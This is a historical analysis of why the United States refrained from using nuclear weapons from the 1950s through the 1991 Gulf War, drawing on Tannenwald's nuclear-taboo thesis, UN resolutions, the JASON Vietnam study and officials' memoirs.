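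The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows the limits of this campaign. On 27 May the Defense Department wanted the council to endorse nuclear weapons for local wars. Dulles called this the wave of the future but thought it premature. He objected first that, as far as he knew, even the so-called small weapons were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, interrupted to say that engineers were developing weapons with 5 or 10 per cent of the power of the one used at Nagasaki.

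Dulles then said that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought using nuclear weapons was wrong on religious grounds, and that every assistant secretary in the State Department had warned of disastrous reactions abroad. If the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see the country as "a ruthless military power", as it had once seen Germany. Dulles expected opposition to fade once the allies learned how limited the new weapons could be.

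Smaller bombs did not reassure the public, though they should have if people had objected only to widespread devastation. By the end of the 1950s, Eisenhower and Dulles had to concede that people still put even battlefield nuclear weapons in a separate category from conventional weapons.

The council nevertheless adopted a policy to "consider them as conventional weapons from a military point of view". In July 1959 State Department officials were still trying to get that phrase removed, and the argument was unresolved when Eisenhower left office in January 1961. He and Dulles had given nuclear weapons to every armed service but had not persuaded the public that they were normal weapons.

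### Soviet proposals and votes at the United Nations

Throughout the 1940s and 1950s the Soviet Union proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons as a first step towards disarmament. It had an obvious interest in a ban, because it had the larger conventional army and the United States relied more on the bomb. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 326th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Strauss told the council in June 1957 that a total ban would give the Soviet Union a great military advantage, and that this was why it encouraged the belief that nuclear weapons killed indiscriminately.

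Western governments rejected a ban without verified disarmament, but they did not want to appear opposed to disarmament. Both superpowers therefore kept attending disarmament talks while building up their arsenals. In what Tannenwald calls rhetorical entrapment, even governments that took part cynically helped keep nuclear weapons on the agenda as something they ought to abolish.

Decolonization gave smaller states enough votes in the UN General Assembly to press the issue. On 24 November 1961 the Assembly's *Resolution 1653 (XVI)*, sponsored by African and Asian states, declared that any state using nuclear weapons would commit "a crime against mankind and civilization". It described nuclear war as an attack on mankind in general, because countries outside the war would suffer too. Fallout from nuclear tests had already shown that the weapons could harm people in other countries.

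In the same day's debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961), the American delegate, Arthur Dean, called the votes for the declaration "wasted". He argued that it provided no protection against attack and that the Soviet Union intended to ignore it. He also said that the UN Charter permits self-defence without mentioning any particular weapon, and that the real crime was aggression. The United States would have voted for the text if the Assembly had accepted Italian amendments meant to reconcile it with the Charter. Dean was defending an older moral view, in which a weapon is neutral and its use may be right or wrong, whereas the declaration condemned the weapon itself, whoever held it.

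The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (1961) passed with 55 votes in favour, 20 against and 26 abstentions, according to its catalogue entry. Ten days earlier, the committee vote had been 60 in favour and 16 against. Canada, which had abstained in committee, now voted against, recalling that states had broken every earlier declaration against a particular weapon. The narrow majority of the 103 members that voted to condemn all nuclear use included the Soviet Union, which by Dean's count had just carried out about fifty nuclear tests in three months.

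The resolution was not binding, but the pressure affected American diplomacy. Internal documents show that officials repeatedly felt they had to "show progress" on arms control. In 1966 some recommended promising not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, partly to fend off demands for a complete no-first-use pledge. They were making tactical concessions to a norm that their government still opposed.

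### Leaders' convictions and the habit of non-use

On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he placed the bombs under the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of the armed forces. He defended this decision by saying that the bomb killed civilians, a reason he repeated to reporters during the Korean War. Truman also began an immense nuclear build-up, and in April 1951 he ordered an exception to civilian custody. Still, an early president who thought of the bomb as an ordinary weapon could have given it to the military, and Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might never have developed.

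In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Dean Rusk, by then secretary of state, let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. They also blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorized launches. NATO, however, officially continued to threaten first use. McNamara and Rusk had both military and moral reasons. Tannenwald's category of personal conviction does not separate the two, since it covers leaders who thought the weapons useless as well as those who thought them wrong.

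Each war or crisis that ended without nuclear use also made later use harder. After Korea, the Joint Chiefs worried about the precedent of non-use and asked for a clear decision on whether they could count on these weapons. The United States did not use them in 1954, when France was losing at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, or in the confrontations with China over the islands near Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958. In 1953 Dulles had wanted to change opinion to suit American strategy, but during the 1958 crisis he questioned the strategy itself. He asked whether the United States was right to rely on nuclear weapons if its allies' hostility would stop it from using them outside Europe, except in reply to a Soviet attack.

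Tannenwald, like Paul, thinks that a long practice can become an obligation, and she compares the process to custom in international law. The practice may begin for any reason, including a shortage of bombs, but it is not a norm until people believe that breaking it would be wrong. In this period, the protests and the UN resolutions added that belief.

### Treaties

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers into serious arms control. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon, and the treaty confirmed that nuclear weapons were a special case. Because it allowed underground tests, it did not stop the arms race, but it eliminated most of the fallout that had led people to protest.

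Nuclear-weapon-free zones applied the idea to regions. On the day of its 1961 declaration, the General Assembly also asked members to treat Africa as a denuclearized zone, after France had tested bombs in the Sahara. The United States abstained. Latin American states went further in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Mexico had first proposed. The United States joined a protocol to the treaty, accepting for the first time a legal restriction on its right to use nuclear weapons.

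The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibited most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It allowed the five declared nuclear states to keep theirs for the time being but obliged them to pursue disarmament. During the negotiations, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as excavation blasts. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961, wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear explosion. The agency had a professional interest in preserving the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, which Dulles had called false.

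None of these three treaties prohibits the use of nuclear weapons in general. Tannenwald argues that they still raised the burden of proof, because each added a place where a government would have to defend using the weapons.

### Whose interests the norm served

Tannenwald's strongest argument is that the norm grew against the stated wishes of the United States, and the evidence for this in the 1950s is good. The most powerful country in the world used money, propaganda and diplomacy to promote a different norm, under which small nuclear weapons were acceptable. If international norms simply reflected the wishes of the strongest state, that norm should have taken hold.

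The argument is weaker against self-interest in general, because the Soviet Union was also powerful and the norm served its interests. Tannenwald accepts that Soviet propaganda helped, but replies that American leaders could have dismissed it more easily if Western protesters and developing countries had not held similar views. Her reply is plausible, but it means that a popular movement and Soviet strategy produced the norm together. Whether the movement would have been enough without the Soviet Union cannot be tested.

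Sceptics can also argue that, once each superpower could destroy the other, stalemate would have produced a convention of Schelling's kind anyway. Tannenwald answers that stalemate mattered only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared, but her own conclusion dates the capacity for mutual devastation to the late 1950s. By then Dulles, in a conversation published by the National Security Archive, was already questioning whether the United States could survive a massive use of nuclear weapons, and he said that its allies were coming to doubt that it would start a general nuclear war. The American campaign to make the weapons ordinary was therefore failing at about the time stalemate set in, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the taboo from those of stalemate. The complaints of 1953 are better evidence for Tannenwald because they came before the stalemate.

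The weapons' destructiveness is another possible explanation, particularly after the hydrogen bomb. It explains why people feared nuclear war, but not why they rejected small nuclear weapons while tolerating incendiary raids that killed as many people as an atomic bomb. In 1977–78, for example, public opposition led President Jimmy Carter to shelve the neutron bomb, which produced less blast and heat than other nuclear weapons but more radiation. It was hardly more inhumane than the huge warheads already in the American arsenal. People opposed it largely because they feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable.

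The treaties fit a self-interested explanation better than the protests do. The United States accepted a test ban it found acceptable and a non-proliferation treaty that kept other countries from getting the bomb, but it refused a general ban on use, which would have weakened its promise to defend Europe. The campaign seems to best explain why a norm appeared so early and covered even small nuclear weapons, while superpower interest probably explains more about which of the campaign's demands became law.

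### What made the campaign possible

Four conditions helped the campaigners, and people who want to build norms for artificial intelligence cannot take any of them for granted.

Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests could describe what the weapons had done to them, and some families still do. In *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), Democracy Now! interviewed Karina Lester, whose father lost his sight because of the British tests in South Australia in 1953.

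All sides could also see the line between use and non-use, as Schelling's idea of a convention requires, so a norm against use did not need inspectors.

The United Nations gave weak states a forum where each had one vote and the nuclear powers had to answer in public. The General Assembly could take up nuclear weapons every year, though it could not compel any state to act.

Finally, the norm had time to develop. Nuclear weapons were difficult to build, and later non-proliferation policies slowed their spread further, so only a few governments had to restrain themselves while opinion changed. Opinion changed slowly, and in 1994 slightly more than half of Americans still approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

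### A norm against use, not possession

In a 2010 interview, Tannenwald acknowledged that the antinuclear movement of the 1950s sought disarmament but achieved hardly any before the end of the Cold War. In her view, its main success was to make it impossible to think of nuclear weapons as just another weapon.

The resulting norm still lets some states own nuclear weapons and plan to use them, which is one of Paul's reasons for not calling it a taboo. Tannenwald replies to such critics that a prohibition develops gradually, as people accept fewer exceptions, and that nuclear use has become unthinkable in many situations where officials once considered it. With this reply she reasonably describes a strong norm, but she also concedes that governments have kept an exception for the gravest emergencies, when the norm would matter most.

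International law contains a similar exception. In 1996 the World Court advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The court also declined to infer a legal duty from fifty years of non-use, because states disagreed about whether they had refrained out of obligation. It found that the General Assembly's resolutions did not establish such a duty either, because so many members had voted against them or abstained.

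The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans both the possession and the use of nuclear weapons for the states that join. According to Democracy Now!, 101 countries have joined or are joining, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and neither have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The declaration also expressed alarm that states were relying more on nuclear deterrence and modernizing their arsenals.

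## The Vietnam War, 1965–1972

In Vietnam the United States failed to defeat an opponent that had no nuclear weapons, despite heavy bombing and the loss of 58,000 American lives. U.S. officials had said repeatedly that they could not accept defeat. By mid-1967 the United States had about 3,200 nuclear weapons on land in the Pacific region, and more aboard aircraft carriers, so officials could no longer cite a small stockpile as a reason for not using them, as they could in Korea.

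They also seem to have worried little about nuclear retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that this fear had very little to do with non-use. He thought nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and airfields might have killed fewer people than the war did. For these reasons, *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) treats the war as one of the strongest tests of the taboo. Two rival explanations for non-use are that the weapons would not have worked against guerrillas in forests and that using them might have brought China or the Soviet Union into the war.

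### Johnson's advisers

American military plans for nuclear use mainly concerned a war with China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. In March of that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that nuclear attacks would have "a far greater probability" of stopping a Chinese invasion than conventional ones. Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, saw no way to hold off a large communist army on the ground without nuclear weapons.

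Johnson's civilian advisers were much less willing to consider nuclear weapons. At a meeting in November 1964, McNamara said he could not imagine a case for using them. Bundy thought military and political pressure to do so might arise, but nobody pursued the point. Rusk later said he had opposed their use because of fallout, political costs, a lack of good targets, adequate conventional alternatives and, above all, the killing of civilians. Bundy believed McNamara and Rusk would both have resigned if Johnson had asked for a decision to use the bomb.

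During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, proposed using small nuclear weapons to strip the leaves from trees along South Vietnam's borders. Johnson replied that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". Saying so could win him votes, although Bundy thought he also meant it.

In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum against escalating the war. In its passage on nuclear weapons, he seems to have assumed that they would work. He argued that the public saw no real difference between small and large ones, and that using even one would greatly damage American prestige, especially among non-white nations. Elsewhere in the memorandum he wrote that the Soviet Union probably could not stand by if the United States used nuclear weapons against China.

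McNamara's public statements were less consistent than his private opposition. In April 1965 he told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that inhibitions on using nuclear weapons were "NOT overwhelming". He said that the drawbacks, including propaganda effects and "fallout on innocents", were too great under current circumstances, but perhaps not under future ones. He may have been trying to frighten North Vietnam. After the remarks appeared in the newspapers, he said that there was no military requirement for nuclear weapons. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had played no part and that nuclear use had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. But he was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and in 1965 he had talked as if he were weighing consequences, as many respondents in modern surveys do.

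### The JASON study

JASON is a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon. In the spring of 1966 one member, the physicist Freeman Dyson, heard a senior official say that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three colleagues were appalled and asked the Pentagon for permission to study the question. Their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), examined the military consequences if the United States used nuclear weapons on the battlefield and the war did not spread.

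The four men spent a total of three working months on the study, relying on existing war games and targeting studies. They considered only military targets in the war zone and left out attacks on cities, partly to avoid moral and political judgments.

Dyson and his colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was finding enemy troops, not destroying them. In one exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft flew eight sorties over an array of test targets, including an infantry company and a missile site, and its crew spotted none of them. War games by the RAND Corporation had made nuclear weapons look very effective. In one game, 34 of them killed 33,000 invading troops. But the invaders in these games had not adapted to nuclear attack, while North Vietnamese soldiers moved in small groups under the trees. Dyson and his colleagues thought the RAND estimates were probably ten times too high.

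Nuclear weapons could have cut supply routes, but only in very large numbers. One weapon was equivalent to about 12 conventional bombing sorties. American aircraft had flown more than 28,000 sorties against North Vietnam in a year, so matching them would have taken about 2,400 nuclear weapons, or roughly 3,000 without the bombing pause that year. Porters and bicycles would still have got through. Nuclear explosions could also have blocked trails with fallen trees, but the enemy could probably have reopened many of the trails in a month or two, and the tactic could not be repeated with the same trees.

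Fallout would have made an even worse barrier. The scientists calculated that a man who walked at three miles an hour across a two-week-old strip of fallout would receive a dose of

800 × Y/L rem

where Y is the fission yield in megatons and L the length of the front in miles. A rem is a unit of radiation dose. To give him even 40 rem, which he would hardly notice, the United States would have to explode one megaton for every 20 miles of front and repeat this every two weeks. People living 200 miles downwind would receive 600 × Y/L, or 30 rem, each time. If the wind blew towards them half the year, they would receive about 400 rem. The barrier would therefore be a lethal threat to distant villagers, while a soldier could cross it twice without noticeable effects.

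Bridges, missile sites and airfields, however, were good targets, and nuclear strikes could quickly have closed North Vietnam's ten remaining airfields. Dyson and colleagues also had no doubt that several hundred strikes could defeat a Chinese or North Vietnamese army that massed for a conventional battle. But they expected the United States to gain "no decisive military advantage" against the enemy's actual tactics.

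The United States would have been worse off if the enemy had replied with nuclear weapons. Its forces were crowded into 14 bases with about 70 target areas. About 100 weapons, each a little less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, could have destroyed almost all their ability to fight. Three such explosions could have killed about 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in the war each year. This was the most speculative part of the study, because it depended on the Soviet Union or China supplying the weapons, and the known Soviet ones were too heavy for guerrillas to handle easily. Tannenwald considers Soviet supply unlikely because Moscow kept tight control over its nuclear weapons.

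One of the scientists, Steven Weinberg, later said that his objections were ethical and political. He and his colleagues chose military arguments because they expected the Pentagon to take these more seriously. Like Nitze's official advice on Korea, the report leaves out its writers' moral objections. The most detailed case for the weapons' uselessness therefore came from people who hoped to reach that conclusion, although they showed their calculations and listed the exceptions. It is unclear whether the study influenced anyone. McNamara did not remember it and said he had not needed persuading.

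### The argument about precedent

Dyson and colleagues warned that a nuclear war in Vietnam would encourage insurgents elsewhere to acquire nuclear weapons. Guerrillas could use them against the Panama Canal or Venezuelan oil pipelines, and the United States, with its large fixed bases, would always be more vulnerable than the guerrillas. India's planned civilian reactors alone would produce enough material for about 500 bombs in ten years. This concern about precedent is purely self-interested, because insurgents could learn from Vietnam that nuclear weapons worked against American bases whether or not anyone thought using them was wrong.

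In their broader argument, the scientists wrote that people everywhere recognized the non-use of nuclear weapons as a threshold, "however rational or irrational" the distinction might be, and that crossing it could weaken the barriers to further use. This argument depends on people already recognizing the threshold, but the threshold could be a convention of the kind Schelling described and need not be a moral norm.

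Ball's argument assumed that a norm against nuclear use existed. He wrote that American use of nuclear weapons would free the Soviet Union from "the inhibitions that world sentiment has imposed on it". World sentiment could inhibit Soviet leaders only if people disapproved of nuclear use. But Ball wanted to preserve that disapproval partly because it protected the United States. Even a selfish government can value a norm that restrains its enemies, so his argument about precedent does not settle whether norms or interests explain restraint.

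### Khe Sanh

In January 1968, 15,000 to 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded 6,000 American marines at Khe Sanh. On 31 January a White House aide, Robert Ginsburgh, warned General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of using nuclear weapons would arise if the situation became desperate. Wheeler consulted the commanders, and General William Westmoreland, who led American forces in Vietnam, began to set up a secret study group. According to 19FortyFive, the planning was code-named Operation Fracture Jaw.

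Washington stopped the study almost immediately, fearing a leak. On 2 February Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, suggested offering Westmoreland an extra division so that the generals would not ask for nuclear weapons. The next day Rostow apologized to Johnson for raising the subject with the generals. Wheeler told the president that nuclear weapons should not be needed, but that nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates" if conditions changed dramatically.

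The matter leaked anyway, and Senator Eugene McCarthy raised it in public. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, called the idea "sheer lunacy". Johnson said nobody had recommended using nuclear weapons. In Harris polls taken before and after North Vietnam's Tet offensive that winter, about 25 per cent of Americans favoured using atomic ground weapons and 55 per cent opposed it.

A lack of targets does not easily explain why the United States used no nuclear weapons at Khe Sanh. The enemy had massed around the base, and Westmoreland noted that hardly any civilians lived nearby. He later thought that failing to consider nuclear weapons had been a mistake. But B-52 bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons of conventional explosives on five square miles, and the base held, so Johnson never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing the marines.

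### Nixon and Kissinger

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. He believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and he wanted North Vietnam to think him capable of anything. In February the Joint Chiefs sent his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, five options for frightening North Vietnam into concessions. The last included atomic, biological or chemical weapons, though the planners warned of very strong reactions in Congress, among the public and abroad, particularly in Japan. Kissinger replied that conditions at home and abroad did not allow the risks in these plans and asked for subtler signals.

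That summer, however, Kissinger and a few aides developed Duck Hook, a plan for massive bombing, the mining of harbours and possibly a ground invasion. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, whom Tannenwald cites, the plan included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes, and a separate study covered the railways to China. The surviving evidence is contradictory. Kissinger told his staff that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but he did not rule out using one nuclear device to block a railway pass if nothing else would work. His aide Roger Morris said he had seen nuclear targeting plans. According to the notes to Tannenwald's later article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007), other aides recalled no evidence of a nuclear option, and one of them, Winston Lord, found the idea incredible.

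Nixon cancelled Duck Hook that autumn. In his memoirs he blamed the worldwide uproar over escalation, but one member of the National Security Council staff recalled that Nixon mainly doubted the plan would work. Another staff member, Lawrence Lynn, had argued that the planned blockade would fail. Most of the plan was conventional, so its cancellation is weak evidence about the nuclear part, whichever account is right.

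The White House taping system recorded the best-known exchange on 25 April 1972, as Nixon and Kissinger discussed how to escalate the war. Nixon wanted to bomb North Vietnam's dikes and asked whether this would drown people. Kissinger estimated about 200,000 deaths. Nixon said he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger thought that would be "too much", and Nixon told him to "think big".

This sounds more like frustration than a plan. A week later Nixon rejected using nuclear weapons, invading the North and bombing the dikes, and chose a blockade and heavier bombing instead. On 8 May he told the National Security Council, "Obviously, we are not going to use nuclear weapons", but added that they should leave the threat hanging over the enemy. He apparently expected no disagreement, though he did not explain why this was obvious.

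His explanations elsewhere varied. In 1964 he had written that using nuclear weapons would be unnecessary and disastrous for world opinion. In his memoirs he said that it would have caused an uproar and hampered efforts to improve relations with the Soviet Union and China. In 1985 he said that the targets had not been military. In May 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that he worried about civilian deaths because he did not want the world to see the president as "a butcher".

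Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong, and that other people's abhorrence restrained him. She suspects that he would have used them if he could have kept it secret, as he tried to do with the bombing of Cambodia. A chance to use them secretly would have shown whether he had internalized the norm or only feared the social penalty for breaking it, but he never had that chance because a nuclear explosion would have been much harder to hide.

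### Usefulness, escalation or exclusion

Military uselessness is a strong explanation for not using nuclear weapons against guerrillas. Even Edward Teller, a physicist and longstanding champion of nuclear weapons, called people who wanted to use them in Vietnam "idiots" because the weapons would not work against guerrillas. But uselessness does not explain why the United States held back at Khe Sanh, or why McNamara opposed using nuclear weapons against China. Doubts about effectiveness also did not stop the United States from continuing conventional bombing for years without decisive results. Officials held nuclear weapons to a higher standard of effectiveness because they expected using them to do much more political damage.

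Tannenwald is inconsistent about what the United States could have gained by using nuclear weapons. She writes that battlefield nuclear weapons might have won the war, but also that they could hardly have changed the outcome, because North Vietnam's leaders expected nuclear attack and were prepared to fight on after millions of deaths. If the second view is right and American officials understood this, Vietnam is a weaker test of the taboo than she suggests.

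Fear of a wider war probably explains more about the Johnson years than Bundy's recollection suggests. The Joint Chiefs thought the danger was low, and intelligence agencies expected China and the Soviet Union to stay out unless the United States took drastic action, such as invading the North. But Johnson and McNamara thought even a small chance of catastrophe was too much. Ball and McNamara later admitted that they had overestimated the threat from China, but fear can restrain people just as effectively when it is mistaken. Tannenwald herself names uncontrolled escalation as the dominant concern for McNamara and others, although in her 2007 article she still calls the taboo's role "critical".

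She replies that the taboo made the danger seem greater, because a small nuclear strike would have looked less like escalation if people had regarded it as ordinary. This is plausible, but the fear of escalation did not depend entirely on the taboo. China had told Washington in 1965 that it would stay out of the war if the United States did not invade North Vietnam or China or bomb the dikes in the North, so purely conventional attacks could also have brought China in.

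The view that nuclear use was morally and politically unacceptable best explains the reaction at Khe Sanh and Nixon's remark that non-use was obvious. For Rusk and perhaps McNamara this was partly a matter of conscience, whereas Nixon seems to have cared mostly about how others would react. *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Preczewski 2016) compared four theories of nuclear restraint and found that none dominated American decisions throughout the Cold War. In Vietnam, too, the explanation varies by official and by proposed use.

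### What silence can show

Tannenwald also sees evidence of a taboo in how little analysis of nuclear options officials requested. She argues that people obey a taboo by not considering the forbidden act at all. McNamara's Pentagon was famous for cost-benefit analysis, but the only known systematic study of using nuclear weapons in the war came from scientists who had proposed it themselves. When Kissinger commissioned a review of options in Vietnam in late 1968, its director, Daniel Ellsberg, refused to include nuclear ones.

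Officials may not have commissioned a study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam simply because they thought the weapons would be pointless against guerrillas. Dyson and colleagues noted that military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear use would not be worth the political damage. Officials had not stopped thinking about nuclear weapons, since they included them in their plans for a war with China.

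Khe Sanh is harder to explain by the military uselessness of nuclear weapons alone. If that had been the only problem, a study would have taken up some officers' time and perhaps reassured the president. Instead, his advisers stopped it before it reached a conclusion. Their fear of a leak suggests that they expected a social penalty, though not necessarily that they believed nuclear use was wrong.

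Samuel Cohen, a RAND physicist who wanted to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, came closer to testing the stigma itself. In 1965 he described imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One was a giant cannon that would use a small nuclear explosion, possibly inside the United States, to fire conventional explosives hundreds of miles. The battlefield effects would be entirely conventional, but by Cohen's account the planners unanimously rejected it. He concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects. The only evidence is the recollection of a frustrated advocate, and the planners may also have rejected the cannon because the idea seemed absurd.

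Secrecy may partly explain why the files record so little discussion of nuclear weapons. In December 1965 McNamara mentioned to Johnson by telephone "certain very dangerous alternatives" that he would not put in writing. If he meant nuclear weapons, officials discussed them more than the files show.

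## The Gulf War of 1991 and other wars against non-nuclear opponents

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991 and had driven them out of Kuwait by the end of February. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its former ally the Soviet Union had joined in warning it not to use chemical weapons. American officials therefore had less reason to fear nuclear retaliation than in Korea or Vietnam.

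Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it had used chemical ones against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. It also had the world's fourth-largest army, and experts feared heavy American losses. According to Tannenwald, American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. She concedes that the war may not be a good test of the taboo, because the coalition was never in the kind of trouble that she thinks would have made leaders consider using nuclear weapons.

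### Seventeen weapons for one division

In mid-October 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about nuclear options. Powell answered that they should not even think about it, because "we're not going to let that genie loose". According to *My American Journey*, a Time article drawn from Powell's memoir, Cheney agreed but was curious what an attack would require. Powell's staff found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division dispersed in the desert. Powell wrote that the results unnerved him and that he had them destroyed after showing them to Cheney.

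By his own account, Cheney was more than curious. In an interview in the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, he said he had to ask for the study several times because Powell did not want to give him the numbers. The study's estimate was 17 nuclear weapons for one division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Cheney said he was "perfectly prepared" to recommend that the government consider tactical nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons and he thought it made sense.

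The study weakens Tannenwald's assumption that the desert offered very favourable conditions for small nuclear weapons. Her reasons are that Iraqi troops were massed far from civilians and that many other targets were underground. But at 17 weapons per division, attacking three divisions would have taken about fifty, which is a nuclear campaign rather than a single limited strike. Bunkers may have been better targets than troops.

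Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, concludes from Powell's account that the reasons for ruling out nuclear weapons were operational and tactical, not moral. Arms Control Wonk's *Colin Powell* likewise describes him as a soldier who knew that nuclear weapons did not help in seizing and holding ground. However, Powell objected before he had seen the study. His remark about the genie suggests that he was worried about setting a precedent that would be hard to undo, but it does not show that he thought nuclear use was wrong.

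### A threat the president had ruled out

At Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. Tannenwald takes this from the memoirs of Bush, his national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, and Secretary of State James Baker. She adds that the war plans for the region contained no nuclear options.

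The decision may have been less final than it sounds, and nobody knows whether Bush would have kept to it if gas had killed thousands of American soldiers. Cheney could not recall discussing a nuclear response with Bush, and he said that a chemical attack would have led to "a big meeting in the White House" to consider the options. The memoirs also appeared after a quick victory, when it was easy to take credit for restraint.

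In public, officials left open the possibility of nuclear use. Bush said in August that Iraqi use of chemical weapons would be "intolerable". On 9 January 1991 Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter in which Bush warned Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, supporting terrorism or destroying Kuwait's oil fields. According to *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013), Baker told Aziz that Americans would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it. He also threatened to remove the Iraqi government.

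Baker later called this policy "calculated ambiguity". In February Bush said he preferred to leave Saddam with a "very fuzzy interpretation" of what the United States might do. Cheney told reporters that the government ruled no options in or out. He said years later that the warning clearly implied nuclear weapons, because the United States was not going to use chemical or biological ones.

Vague wording let officials benefit from a threat they did not intend to carry out. They knew that the chance of nuclear retaliation was close to zero, but Saddam had to make his own estimate, and even a small chance might restrain him. Because nobody had explicitly promised a nuclear strike, officials could have answered a chemical attack with conventional weapons without breaking their word. The vagueness also made the threat less alarming to allies, who had reacted strongly when Truman spoke openly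 about the atomic bomb in 1950.

The administration kept the secret poorly. On 7 January, two days before the Geneva meeting, the *Washington Post* reported in a front-page headline that the United States had ruled out nuclear and chemical arms in the Gulf. Vice President Dan Quayle later said he could not imagine Bush using either. Terrill notes that Iraqi intelligence relied heavily on the American press, so Saddam could have learned that the threat was a bluff, and if he still took it seriously, he did not believe the reports available to him.

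Iraq never used its chemical weapons against the coalition, but the warning may not have been the reason. Buch and Sagan point out that Aziz refused to deliver the letter, and that Saddam told interrogators after his capture that he had not known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. Baker had also threatened to remove Saddam's government if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, so holding back chemical weapons would not necessarily have kept him in power. Iraq also burned Kuwait's oil fields despite the letter's warning against it. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam treated chemical and biological weapons as a last resort, to be used if, for example, the coalition marched on Baghdad.

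Baker gave a different account. Isegoria's blog post *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes him as saying in 2010 that Saddam recalled the substance of the Geneva warning when asked after his capture why he had not used chemical weapons. Terrill thinks the threats did matter, but that Saddam was also confident he could fight the coalition to a standstill with conventional weapons.

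American officials evidently felt free to hint that they might use nuclear weapons, though they had decided not to. If there was a norm, it restrained the use of nuclear weapons much more than threats to use them. The bluff depended on Iraqi doubts about the norm, since Iraq could have ignored the hint if it had been sure that Americans would never use the bomb.

The bluff was also risky, because Bush would have faced pressure to carry out the threat if Iraq had used gas anyway. Baker called his warning a promise, and Terrill thinks Baker deliberately staked American credibility on a harsh response. Buch and Sagan quote Scowcroft's later view that it is "bad practice" to threaten something you do not intend to do.

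### Civilized states and heavy bombing

The Gulf War is Tannenwald's main evidence that the taboo had come to affect how Americans saw themselves. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said of tactical nuclear weapons that "we just don't do things like that". President François Mitterrand of France publicly rejected them as "barbarian methods", and commentators warned that the United States would become a pariah if it used them. Tannenwald calls this a constitutive effect, because officials treated restraint as part of being a civilized country.

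Other remarks suggest fear of a social penalty. One senior army planner said that whoever used a nuclear weapon would lose "the moral high ground", and officers worried that even threatening to use one could break up the coalition. CIA director William Webster said that breaking a 45-year-old taboo would appal people. Officials praised the taboo in public in 1991, a real change from 1953, when Eisenhower and Dulles complained about it in secret. But public praise is weak evidence of motive, and Sununu's remark is second-hand.

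Cheney is a better witness because he wanted to know about the nuclear option and met resistance. He said that unconventional weapons were "outside the box" for most officers and that the subject made them uncomfortable. His account fits Tannenwald's finding that senior officials hardly considered nuclear use. A civilian Pentagon official told her that the weapons "were not part of our mindset".

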